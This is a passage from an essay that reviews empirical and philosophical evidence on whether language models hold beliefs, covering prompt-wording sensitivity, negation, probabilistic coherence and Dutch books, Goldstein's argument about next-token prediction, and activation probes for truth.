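GPT-5 probably gave most weight to whichever outcome the prompt mentioned, rather than taking the two wordings to describe different odds. When Zhang and colleagues stated both the chance of success and the chance of failure in the prompt, the rate of changed recommendations fell to 6.7%, about the same as for repeats. An instruction to work out the missing number and rely on the underlying odds was less effective, leaving a rate of 22.8%. GPT-5 can almost certainly subtract 40 from 100, so an inability to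 work out the missing number is unlikely to explain the changes.

A model can change its recommendation from "uncertain" to "no" without changing its view of any fact, so the change may not be a failure of belief. The scenarios mostly don't say how much the person would mind failing, so there is often no right answer. But a believer is supposed to use its beliefs to decide what to do, and these models used the same odds differently depending on the prompt's wording. That is some evidence for the second premise of the sceptical argument, although people do the same thing.

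In hard choices, even plain paraphrases can change what small models decide. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters moral dilemmas, medical triage cases, legal disputes and conflicts between personal obligations, each with two options. Rewriting a scenario to emphasize particular values changed the decision in 36% to 47% of cases, depending on the model. A paraphrase without that slant changed it in 18% to 22%. Without this comparison, the slant's effect would have seemed roughly twice as large as it was. Describing an option more vividly changed decisions no more often than an ordinary paraphrase did.

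Some of the value-laden versions arguably also change the facts. In one, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", and a reader who saw only the second version would have less reason to remove the post.

Hwang and colleagues also recorded how far the probabilities of the two options moved, which helps to separate near-ties from real changes. Plain paraphrase flipped Llama 3.1 8B's answer 18% of the time. In most of those flips (14.1 of the 18 percentage points), the probability of each option shifted by less than 15 points, so the two options were already close to tied before the paraphrase. For the Mistral and Qwen models, most flips involved larger shifts, so near-ties can't explain them.

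### Political opinions and questions without an answer

A model with no political opinions might give varying answers about politics. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked 43 models to vote on 1,221 bills from the US Congress, decide Supreme Court cases and answer 46 survey questions. Repeating a prompt at temperature zero nearly always gave the same result, with a median Fleiss' kappa above 0.95 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Changing the order of the options made little difference except to the smallest model.

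The prompts told each model to play a role, such as a member of the House of Representatives. Aldahoul and colleagues therefore describe their results as positions a model expresses in a role, and they deny that a model has a single underlying ideology to measure. They report that their main conclusions held when they repeated the analysis with other wordings and with no role. That doesn't show that individual answers stayed the same, since a model could change its vote on many bills and keep the same average position.

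Aldahoul and colleagues found another kind of inconsistency, in which a model could be to the left of committed Democrats on one topic and to the right of committed Republicans on another. This is not evidence against belief, because a person can consistently want both stricter gun laws and lower immigration. The models' mixture of views also resembled that of ordinary voters.

*DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) tested models on short stories about two people from different social groups. Each story was followed by a question that it gave too little information to answer, so the correct choice was "Unknown". On average across eight open models, answers leaned towards the stereotype about twice as strongly when the question had a negative slant, such as who is bad at something, as when it was neutral or positive.

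Llama 3.2 3B's scores may reflect a habit of guessing, although the models at first seem to hold prejudiced beliefs that only some wordings bring out. On stories about disability, it scored 28.1 on negative questions, leaning towards the stereotype, and −13.3 on positive ones, leaning against it. A model that tended to pick the disabled person whatever the question was would produce this pattern, because that choice fits the stereotype when the question is who is bad at something and goes against it when the question is who is good. Such a habit would resemble the lean towards "no" in the river and salt flat trials. It wouldn't explain Qwen 2.5 3B, whose answers on the same topic leaned towards the stereotype under both kinds of question, at 10.6 and 45.8.

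### Being right every time

Most of these studies used models that are small or no longer current. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google researchers published in November, tests the reliability of models including the newest ones. It has 544 easy questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with an original question and three variants. On a single try, the best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When the researchers required consistency, the average for those five fell to 85.8%.

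The second figure sounds worse than it is, because the scoring rule is very strict. A model passes a family of four questions only if it answers each question correctly four times, for 16 correct answers in all (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on single tries. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have passed about 70% of the families (0.978 to the power of 16). It passed 92.4%, so its errors were concentrated in a few families, and it answered the great majority of questions correctly every time. Weaker models were far less consistent, and the worst passed 18.6% of the families.

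The exam also overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The questions weren't trivial for people either. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, lower than the best models scored.

Little of this concerns paraphrase, because the variants change the objects or the layout as well as the wording. A model that passes one and fails another may have been answering about two different pictures. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 316 of the 544 questions include an image, and that mistakes in perceiving an image made up 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path and miscounting objects. Someone who counts four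 mugs and then five has miscounted, but we don't conclude that they had no belief about the mugs either time. Extra reasoning helped much more on text and symbols than on images, which suggests that the model had the ability to avoid at least some of its failures on text but didn't use it.

### Well-known facts, obscure facts and opinions

Inconsistent opinions are the weakest evidence that models lack beliefs. A model that recommends a treatment under one wording and hedges under another may simply have no settled view about it, and people without a settled view are also easy to sway. Unstable advice does count against saying that the model holds that particular opinion. A developer's claim that a model "believes in" some policy ought to be accepted only if the model supports the policy consistently across a few paraphrases.

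Inconsistent answers about obscure facts are even weaker evidence that a model lacks beliefs, because guessing would also produce them. The human check by Hua and colleagues fits this explanation. Gemma-2 was either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12 on 86% of the school science questions, but on only 52% of those from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model and templates were the same in both cases. With 50 questions in each set, the percentages are rough, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

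Consistency about an obscure fact is more informative. If a model gives the same unusual answer, such as the name of a minor composer, under a dozen wordings, chance is a poor explanation. But researchers have to compare the answers themselves, not just whether they were correct. The highest figure in the human check, 88%, was for GPT-4.1-mini on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. If only correctness were compared, a model that named 12 different wrong people in answer to one of those questions would count as perfectly consistent.

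Inconsistency about well-known facts would count most against the view that models have beliefs. If a model answered Warsaw to one question about Curie's birthplace and Paris to another, we couldn't explain the difference by saying it had never come across the fact, and a believer should be able to cope with a change of phrasing. ParaRel is the closest evidence of this kind, but it dates from 2021, before developers routinely trained models on instructions in many different wordings, and some of its paraphrases may be loose. Later results give less support to the sceptical view. Even a small model like Gemma-2 had nearly the same accuracy on school science when the template changed, and the leading models in Humanity's First Exam were usually right 16 times out of 16.

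The question is still open, because none of these later studies took facts that a current model plainly has, paraphrased the facts themselves and compared the results with a same-wording baseline. The best remaining evidence for the sceptic is probably the legal, medical and other cases from Kim and colleagues, in which models often got individual questions right but rarely got every version of a case right. Some of those versions negated the question, though, which is harder to handle than a paraphrase.

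## Does a model that accepts both a claim and its negation believe either?

If someone tells us that the pharmacy is open and, a minute later, that it isn't, we can't tell whether they would go there for cough medicine. Believing that the pharmacy is open partly means ruling out that it isn't, and someone who accepts both claims hasn't ruled out either. This makes accepting a claim and its negation seem like stronger evidence against belief than giving different answers when a question is reworded. Someone who is guessing might also accept a claim one day and its negation the next, but guessing wouldn't explain doing so reliably.

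Negation is also a cleaner test than paraphrase, because two paraphrases may differ slightly in meaning, whereas a factual claim and its negation can't both be true or both be false. Rejecting both is easier to excuse than accepting both, since people with no view often say no to each, meaning only that they don't accept it.

### Birds, robberies and the word "not"

In 2020, Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze reported tests of BERT, a Google model that fills in blanks, and similar models on pairs of sentences that differed only in a negation. BERT completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly".

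This is weak evidence that BERT had contradictory beliefs about birds. It was trained to restore missing words, and "fly" is a likely word in any sentence about what birds can or can't do. The simplest explanation is that "cannot" had little effect on the prediction.

Later models answer questions, so they can accept or reject a claim more explicitly. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 of them 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. In some trials, the model had to agree or disagree with the proposal that he should rob the store. In others, the proposal was that he should not. Each model saw each version 30 times. The table gives the share of responses that agreed.

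| Models | "Should", all dilemmas | "Should not", all dilemmas | "Should rob" | "Should not rob" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 24% | 23% | 52% | 0% |
| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 66% | 40% | 2% |
| Four models from Chinese companies | 37% | 79% | 25% | 59% |

If a model always accepted exactly one of the two proposals, its two acceptance rates would add up to 100%. For the small open models they add up to about 47%, so these models mostly rejected both proposals. The models from Chinese companies leaned slightly towards accepting both. The US models' rates add up to 91%, but this average combines errors in opposite directions that partly cancel out. These models usually rejected both proposals about the robbery. On the medical dilemmas, the commercial models as a group agreed with the action 41% of the time and with its negation 93% of the time.

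Elkins and Chun count disagreement with "should not" as endorsement of the action. By this measure, the small models' endorsement rises from 24% to 77% when "not" is added. But someone who thinks an action is permissible but not required can disagree with both "should" and "should not" without contradiction. Elkins and Chun acknowledge this, and reply that two people classified 198 of the responses and found only one that expressed that view.

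The same exercise suggests that the models had not really endorsed robbery either. Of the responses counted as endorsements, 38% were not, mostly because the model's explanation opposed the action. Explanations contradicted the decisions they were supposed to explain in 13% of the whole sample and 32% of the responses from small open models. A model that writes "disagree" beside "He should not rob the store" and then explains why robbery is wrong probably meant to disagree with the robbery. The prompt made this mistake easy because it didn't specify what the model was supposed to agree or disagree with, and it required the decision before the explanation.

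After correcting for such errors, Elkins and Chun estimated that real support for the action was 34% under "should" and 26% under "should not". The sample is small, but this eight-point gap is much less alarming than the small models' apparent jump of 53 points.

The rates for GLM-4.6 and the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 came closest to adding up to 100%, missing by one percentage point. GPT-5.1 missed by six and Llama 3.2 1B by 68. Opposite errors can cancel out in an average, so it is more informative to measure how far apparent endorsement moved across four versions of each dilemma, including two with more complicated conditions. It moved by about 18 points for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, and by 86 for the two worst models, Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-4-mini. Grok 4.1's moved by 47 points without reasoning and 20 with it.

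### Misreading "not" or believing both

FramingQA varies both which option a question names and whether the question contains "not", which helps distinguish several kinds of failure. In the legal case described earlier, the right category was "courts" and a tempting wrong one was "consumer". The table shows how four responders would answer.

| Question | Correct | Ignores "not" | Always agrees | Thinks both categories apply |
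|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this a courts question? | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| This is not a courts question, correct? | no | yes | yes | no |
| Is this a consumer question? | no | no | yes | yes |
| This is not a consumer question, correct? | yes | no | yes | no |

Each of the three faulty responders gets half of the answers right, so a model could score 50% by ignoring every "not" or by agreeing with everything. The nine open models that Kim and colleagues tested did little better, averaging between 52% and 61% on the yes/no questions, with Llama 3.1 70B the best. None of the nine got every yes/no question about any case right, which is unsurprising given such low averages.

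The models did better on multiple-choice questions, which contained no negations. Phi-4 got every version right in 35% of cases, and the worst model, Gemma 3 4B, did so in 1.4%. Negation isn't the only possible reason for the difference, because each case also had about twice as many yes/no versions as multiple-choice ones.

Some of the models seem to have tended to answer yes. In 31% of cases, Mistral 7B was right on every question whose correct answer was yes, but it was never right on every question whose correct answer was no. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 19% and 0.3%. The other models had much smaller gaps, and Phi-3 did slightly better on the questions whose answer was no.

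In English, "no" in reply to "This is not a consumer question, correct?" can mean "No, it isn't". That is the right view of the case, but the scoring counts it as wrong. The models had at most eight tokens for an answer, which left little room to clarify it. A person filling in a form with only "yes" and "no" boxes might make the same mistake.

A model that agrees both that a pharmacy is open and that it is not open may be misreading "not", or it may hold contradictory beliefs. Its other behavior can help distinguish the two. If it misreads "not", the contradiction should disappear when the question uses "closed" instead of "not open". Contradictions involving "not" should also appear on many unrelated topics, and even when the prompt says that the pharmacy is open. If the model has contradictory beliefs, the contradiction should remain when the question uses "closed", and some topics should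 be affected much more than others. Each belief should also influence what the model infers and does, so that it sometimes plans a trip to the pharmacy and sometimes looks for another one. Looking inside the model may not settle the matter, because probes that use activations to classify statements as true or false can also fail on negated sentences.

Neither pair of experiments is this test, but some of the results are relevant to it. In Elkins and Chun's results, the explanations that contradict decisions suggest misreading, as does Grok's improvement when it could reason first. Misreading can't be the only cause, though, because the models were also easy to lead on Kim and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, which had no "not" to misread. Accuracy was 70% to 90% when a question suggested the right option, 55% to 62% when it suggested none, and 48% to 62% when it suggested a wrong one.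 A model that follows whatever the question suggests has at best a weak view of the case, which is different from having two opposed views. None of these results is a clear example of a model believing both a claim and its negation.

### Credences that guarantee a loss

Degrees of belief can conflict in a similar way. The more confident someone is that p, the less room this leaves for not-p, and probability theory makes the relation exact:

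P(p) + P(not-p) = 1

Someone who breaks this rule will accept bets that lose money whatever happens. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives the example of an agent with a credence of 0.6 in one outcome and 0.5 in the only alternative. Suppose the outcomes are rain and no rain tomorrow, and a ticket on each pays $1 if that outcome occurs.

1. The agent considers 60 cents a fair price for the rain ticket and buys it.
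2. It considers 50 cents a fair price for the no-rain ticket and buys that too.
3. Exactly one of the tickets pays out, so the agent receives $1.
4. It has spent $1.10, so it loses 10 cents whatever the weather.

If the two credences add up to less than 1, the agent loses by selling the tickets instead. An agent whose credences added up to only 0.38, the most that the river and salt flat trials allowed, would sell both tickets for a total of 38 cents and then pay out $1. The guaranteed loss per pair of $1 tickets is the difference between the sum of the credences and 1. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and they call credences coherent if no Dutch book can be made against them.

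*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024), an early study of coherence in language models, tested more complicated rules. Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4 and three other models about 24 pairs of events in 2025, such as whether a random day in England would be rainy or cold, with separate questions for each event and each combination. One rule is that the probability of A, plus the probability of B without A, must equal the probability of "A or B". The models broke rules like this systematically, with errors that resembled people's, although the larger models broke them by less.

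Zhu and Griffiths think a model's answers start from coherent probabilities, each of which then moves part of the way towards a default, such as 0.5. Suppose the starting probabilities are 0.3 for A, 0.2 for B without A, and 0.5 for "A or B". If each moves a fifth of the way towards 0.5, the stated probabilities are 0.34, 0.26 and 0.5. The first two now add up to 0.6 instead of 0.5, so a bettor could exploit the model. If this account is right, incoherent answers don't show that the underlying credences are incoherent.

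The simple rule for a claim and its negation would not detect this error, because credences of 0.3 and 0.7 would become 0.34 and 0.66, which still add up to 1.

Models can also be incoherent in how they respond to evidence. Bayes' rule determines how much a new observation should change a probability, given how likely that observation is under each hypothesis. *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared models' revised probabilities with those implied by the models' own starting probabilities and likelihoods, over four fixed hypotheses. Filbry and colleagues ran similar tests and found that reasoning made a large difference. In one example about invented proteins, where the correct probability for a certain protein was 96.7%, Gemma 4 31B gave 64.3% when it had to answer at once and 96.7% when it could reason first.

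### How large are the losses?

A model's answers also tend to be more coherent when its other answers are in the same conversation. Filbry and colleagues built 30 sets of related questions about future events, such as a film's score on a review site. Some sets described one event in two ways, some asked about a narrower and a broader event, and some covered outcomes whose probabilities had to add up to a fixed total. When they asked each question in a new conversation, they could make a Dutch book against the answers to more than half of the sets for nearly every combination of model and rule. In a single conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

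These rates measure how often the answers were incoherent, not how badly, and a Dutch book exists even when credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1.001. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured how much a model would lose. They gave 15 models a stock's recent daily returns and asked, in separate sessions, how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges. In one particularly incoherent set of answers, a model gave 40% to one range, 38.33% to the range next to it and 81.67% to the two together. The parts add up to 78.33%, so a bettor who bought a ticket paying $1 on each part and sold one on the whole, all at the model's prices, would make 3.3 cents for certain.

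For each set of answers, Andrews and Sarkar calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. It averaged 0.2 cents against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, and 19.9 cents against Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent. A loss of 0.2 cents is a poor reason to deny that a model has credences, but a loss of 19.9 cents is much more serious, because then no coherent set of credences comes close to matching the model's answers.

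Adding an irrelevant line such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" made the forecasts of even the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, significantly less coherent. Some of these remarks increased the guaranteed profit about tenfold. Asking about all 14 ranges at once reduced that profit nearly to zero. Chance explains little of this, because 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five runs.

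*Latent Coherence* (Potash 2026) found that newer models can follow the simple rules even without access to their other answers. Potash gave seven models records such as inspection logs and asked each question in a separate call. The probabilities of an event and its negation, or of a full set of alternatives, added up to 1 with a median error of at most 0.02 for every model. Filbry and colleagues' models may have done worse partly because they were older. They were also asked questions that were harder to answer consistently, because the prompts didn't contain the evidence needed to work out a probability.

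Some of Potash's models still failed a harder test, the law of total probability. In one example, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and one of them, a newspaper, may be careful or careless. The correct probability that the newspaper is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless. The overall probability of closure must therefore be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 0.307. A model can get all these numbers wrong and still be coherent, as long as its own answers satisfy the same equation.

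On average, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers were within 1.5 percentage points of what its other answers implied, and Claude Opus 5.5's were within 1.9. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate errors that depended on the wording from those that persisted. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had persistent inconsistencies, equivalent to about 7 to 9 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. Differences in wording can't explain these, and averaging over many answers wouldn't remove them. They are the best evidence here of credences that really conflict, although the conflict is in how several probabilities combine, not between a claim and its negation.

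*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites earlier findings that larger models break the rules of logic and probability less often than smaller ones. Some incoherence is also compatible with having beliefs. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) notes that an agent can truthfully hold beliefs that don't form a valid probability distribution.

### Must a next-word predictor be exploitable?

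In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that better models will still have this problem, because it comes from how they choose their words. A person asked how likely something is can combine everything they think about it into one estimate, but a language model computes how likely each possible answer is to come next and then picks one.

Goldstein makes two assumptions. A model's token probabilities reflect what sentences mean, so its answers about A, about B and about "A or B" come from a single view of the matter. And the model is uncertain, so it spreads its probability over several answers. Suppose A and B can't both happen, and the model gives some probability to each of three estimates:

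| Estimate | Probability the model gives it | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

A model that always gives its most probable answer will answer 30% when asked how likely A is and 40% when asked about B. For "A or B", it will answer 30%, because the second and third estimates agree on that figure and together have a probability of 0.6. The model's answers are incoherent even though each of the three estimates is coherent. If it trades tickets that pay $100 at these prices, it will buy one on A for $30 and one on B for $40, and sell one on "A or B" for $30. It must pass any payout on A or B to the buyer of the third ticket, so it always loses $40.

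A rational person with the same uncertainty would take weighted averages, giving 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", which add up correctly. Goldstein constructs similar cases for choices, in which a model prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and so will pay a little for each swap and end up with the option it had at the start.

Under Goldstein's assumptions, a model that always gives its most probable answer would still pass the simple test with p and not-p. If its most probable answer about p is 30%, its most probable answer about not-p is 70%, because each estimate of one corresponds to exactly one estimate of the other. The model fails the test only if it picks its answers partly by chance, since it might then use one estimate for p and a different one for not-p.

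Goldstein concedes that a model can keep its probabilities consistent within one conversation. If it has already written that A is 30% likely and B is 40% likely, a capable model can infer that "A or B" must be 70% likely. This fits the results of Filbry and colleagues, and those of Andrews and Sarkar when they asked about every range at once.

Most current models have also had reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of for predicting existing text. In a footnote, Goldstein dismisses one form of it, training on human preferences, as irrelevant to the argument. He is right that a model trained this way still computes token probabilities and picks from them. But the argument also requires the model to spread its probability over several answers, and his reasons for expecting this come from next-word prediction. Human text contains many different estimates of how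 likely things are, so a good predictor of text should give some probability to each. He adds that training penalises extreme predictions.

Reinforcement learning can remove that spread. Suppose developers give forecasts more reward the smaller the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't). In the example above, the best single answer about A is then the weighted average, 21%, and the best answers about B and "A or B" are 25% and 46%. A model that learned to give these answers almost every time would be coherent, even though it still produced them one token at a time. Training on human preferences alone gives a weaker incentive for coherence, because raters usually compare responses to one prompt and have no reason to check them against the model's answers to other prompts.

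So the argument doesn't show that a model trained by reinforcement learning must be exploitable. Goldstein's mechanism also probably isn't the main cause of the incoherence in GPT-OSS-120B, the model that Andrews and Sarkar studied most closely. That model nearly always repeated its answers exactly, even at a temperature that would have let them vary, so it can't have been spreading much probability over rival forecasts.

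Goldstein also concludes that an interpretationist has little reason to ascribe beliefs to a model, because its token probabilities explain its output better than beliefs and desires would. People who make incoherent choices are different, he says, because we can still explain most of what they do by their beliefs and desires, plus some noise or a few known biases. But a complete account of someone's neurons would also explain their behaviour better than their beliefs do, and we would still ascribe beliefs to them because beliefs let us predict what they will do without knowing about the neurons. Ascribing credences to GPT-6.1 Sol is useful in the same way. From its answer about the newspaper, we can usually predict its answer about the textile plant to within a couple of percentage points, without looking at its token probabilities.

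## What does a model believe when its internal states and its answers disagree?

Most of the evidence so far comes from what models write. But people sometimes say things they don't believe, and sometimes can't recall a name they know. If models are similar, a model could have a stable belief even when its answers are wrong or inconsistent, and researchers might find that belief in its activations. Coda-Forno and colleagues used a probe to compare facts with their reverses. Probes of this kind can often classify sentences as true or false from the activations alone, sometimes more accurately than the model does when asked.

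### How a probe works

To build a probe for truth, researchers take four steps.

1. They collect sentences that they know to be true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country".
2. They run the model on each sentence and record the activations at one layer, or stage, of the network. They usually take the activations at the end of the sentence, because only then has the model processed all of it. This gives a list of numbers, h, with 4,096 entries in a typical small model.
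3. They fit a list of weights, w, with one weight for each entry of h, and a constant, b. The probe multiplies each entry by its weight, adds up the results and adds b. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns this total into a number between 0 and 1, so the output is σ(w·h + b). Fitting adjusts w and b to bring the output close to 1 for true sentences and 0 for false ones.
4. They test the probe on new sentences, preferably about a new topic, and count any output above 0.5 as "true".

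If h had only two entries, 2 and 1, with weights of 1.5 and −1 and a constant of −0.5, the total would be 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 and the output would be 0.82. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the output rises as the activations move that way. Researchers call the direction a truth direction if it separates true sentences from false ones. The probe's only input is the activations, not the sentences, and fitting it doesn't change the model.

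### Probes that beat the models' own answers

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) give a good reason to expect a text predictor to distinguish truth from falsehood, which is that different text tends to follow each. A writer who says the sun orbits the Earth will probably go on to call this an old misconception, while one who says the Earth orbits the sun is more likely to move on to other planets.

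They used 6,084 sentences on six topics, training classifiers on five topics at a time and testing them on the sixth. The classifiers were small neural networks, which are more flexible than the formula above. At the best layer, average accuracy was 71% for Meta's OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama 2 7B. When they asked OPT directly whether the sentences were true, with worked examples in the prompt, it was right about 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

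A model might write something that its activations mark as false because it picks one token at a time and can't go back. After "Pluto is the", "smallest" is a likely next word because Pluto was once the smallest planet, but few true sentences begin that way. GPT-4 went on to write that Pluto is the smallest dwarf planet, which is false. Azaria and Mitchell add that a true answer may have many possible wordings that split the probability between them, so a single false wording can be the most likely output. However, their classifiers were less accurate on sentences that OPT had written itself, which matter most here. Accuracy on these was 64% at best, or 71% once the researchers had tuned the cut-off for classifying a sentence as true.

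Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had already found a way to fit a probe without labelling any sentences as true or false. They gave the model each yes-or-no question twice, once with each answer attached. They then looked for a probe whose outputs for the two versions, p₁ and p₂, made this quantity as small as possible:

(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

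The first part of the loss penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything by adding 0.25 to the loss when it does. Averaged over five models, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, and the models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time.

Burns and colleagues also put wrong answers to other questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most of the models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy did not fall (it was 82.1% before and 83.8% after). This may mean that UnifiedQA still knew the right answers and was imitating the wrong ones, but that depends on what the probe was detecting.

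### Probes that failed on "not"

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested both methods on Meta's LLaMA 30B. Probes trained on labelled sentences again did well on new topics, with accuracies between 69% and 97%. The researchers then negated some of the sentences, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives accuracy at three of the model's 60 layers.

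| Test sentences | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Negated facts | 37.3% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| Negated facts, after extra training | 60.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% |
| Companies | 74.2% | 76.6% | 72.2% |
| Negated companies | 43.1% | 46.0% | 55.5% |
| Negated companies, after extra training | 59.6% | 62.9% | 56.7% |

About half of the negated sentences were true, so random guessing would have scored 50%. Five of the six probes trained without negated sentences scored lower. If "not" had no effect on a probe's output, its right answers would become wrong ones, and accuracy at layer 56 would drop from 82% to about 18%. Accuracy was actually 37%, which suggests that "not" affected the probe's output, but usually not enough to change its answer. Even after extra training that included the original, unnegated versions of the test sentences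 and negated sentences from the other topic, the probes did only a little better than chance.

The method without labels scored between 50% and 57% on such pairs of sentences, where 50% is the lowest possible score. At the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one. These outputs satisfy the formula almost perfectly, because they add up to about 1 and one of them is close to 0, but the probe had only learned to detect negation. Burns and colleagues had tried to prevent this by subtracting each group's average activations, but it didn't help when Levinstein and Herrmann did the same.

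They argue that better data would not fully solve the problem. A probe trained on labelled sentences might instead track whether a sentence is commonly believed, appears in textbooks or is acceptable to say. Researchers can label only sentences whose truth they are sure of, and most of these are commonly believed too. Requiring the probe's probabilities to be coherent doesn't single out truth either. The probabilities of "true and commonly believed" and "false or not commonly believed" add up to 1, just as those of "true" and "false" do.

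Levinstein and Herrmann don't conclude that models lack beliefs. An investor who cares only about profit still needs beliefs about companies, and a system that only predicts text may likewise need to keep track of what is true. Their experiments count against these particular probes, but probes of other layers might have done better. Levinstein and Herrmann tested only the last few layers, while Azaria and Mitchell got their best results for Llama 2 from the middle of the network.

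A later paper, *Truth is Universal*, reports a classifier that was designed to handle negation and distinguishes simple true statements from simple false ones with 94% accuracy. According to Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, the paper explains the earlier failure by saying that truth affects activations along two directions, one of which depends on whether the sentence contains a negation.

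In a simplified version, let g be the general direction and p the one that depends on negation. Being true shifts a sentence's activations by g + p if the sentence doesn't contain "not", and by g − p if it does. A probe trained only on sentences without "not" learns to measure movement along g + p, so on negated sentences it detects (g + p)·(g − p) = |g|² − |p|². If p is longer than g, this is negative, and the probe scores false negated sentences higher than true ones. A probe trained on both kinds of sentence can pick out g.

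The model may have had a general truth direction that the early probes missed, but that direction might still track what people commonly believe rather than what is true.

### Right answers that a model ranks first but never gives

If a model has the right answer to a question but can't produce it, a probe should be able to distinguish that answer from wrong ones. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inside-Out* on three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the right one if it was missing. They then calculated K, the share of all pairs of right and wrong answers in which a given measure scored the right answer higher.

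One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table shows three ways of scoring the answers from Google's Gemma 2 9B.

| Answer | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" when asked to check it | Probe's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
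| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Over all the questions, the probe's K was higher than that of the best measure based on the model's output by 57% for Gemma, 14% for Llama and an average of 40% across the three models. These are relative differences, so a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 would count as 40%. In 7.2% of cases, the probe ranked the right answers above all the wrong ones even though the model had not produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

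Gekhman and colleagues say that a model "perfectly knows" an answer in such cases, but their standard is much weaker than belief, as the Volvo example shows. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" 0.465 and "Volvo" 0.080, and by the usual cut-off it classified all six answers as false. It still got a perfect K because it ranked them in the right order. K is also defined as an average over different wordings of a question, but the researchers used only one wording of each to save computing time. Their result therefore doesn't show that the hidden information is more stable under rewording than the answers are.

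Part of the gap is the difference between recognising an answer and recalling it. The probe can rank "Volvo Buses" only after a researcher has put the name in the text, and the model can then draw on whatever it has stored about that company. Offering a choice of answers also helped with the reversal curse. Gekhman and colleagues compare the failure to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. Asking the model to check a proposed answer always worked best among the output-based measures, so a user can get some of this information by asking that way. The comparison may also favour the probe, because it was trained on labelled examples and the other measures had no training.

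### A truth direction that flips during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that a probe's readings can change with what the conversation is about, which makes it harder to treat a probe as a guide to what a model believes. They fitted a probe to Gemma 3 27B on questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", using the activations computed as the model processed the answer "yes" or "no". For each question, they subtracted the probe's score for the wrong answer from its score for the right one. This margin is positive when the probe scores the right answer higher.

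A prompt that announced "opposite day" and gave two examples of reversed answers made the margin negative. The probe might have been tracking the answer that suited the situation, which in ordinary conversation is usually the true one. So the researchers fitted a new probe on a mixture of ordinary and opposite-day prompts. This mixture favoured a direction that stayed aligned with truth even when the model had to answer falsely.

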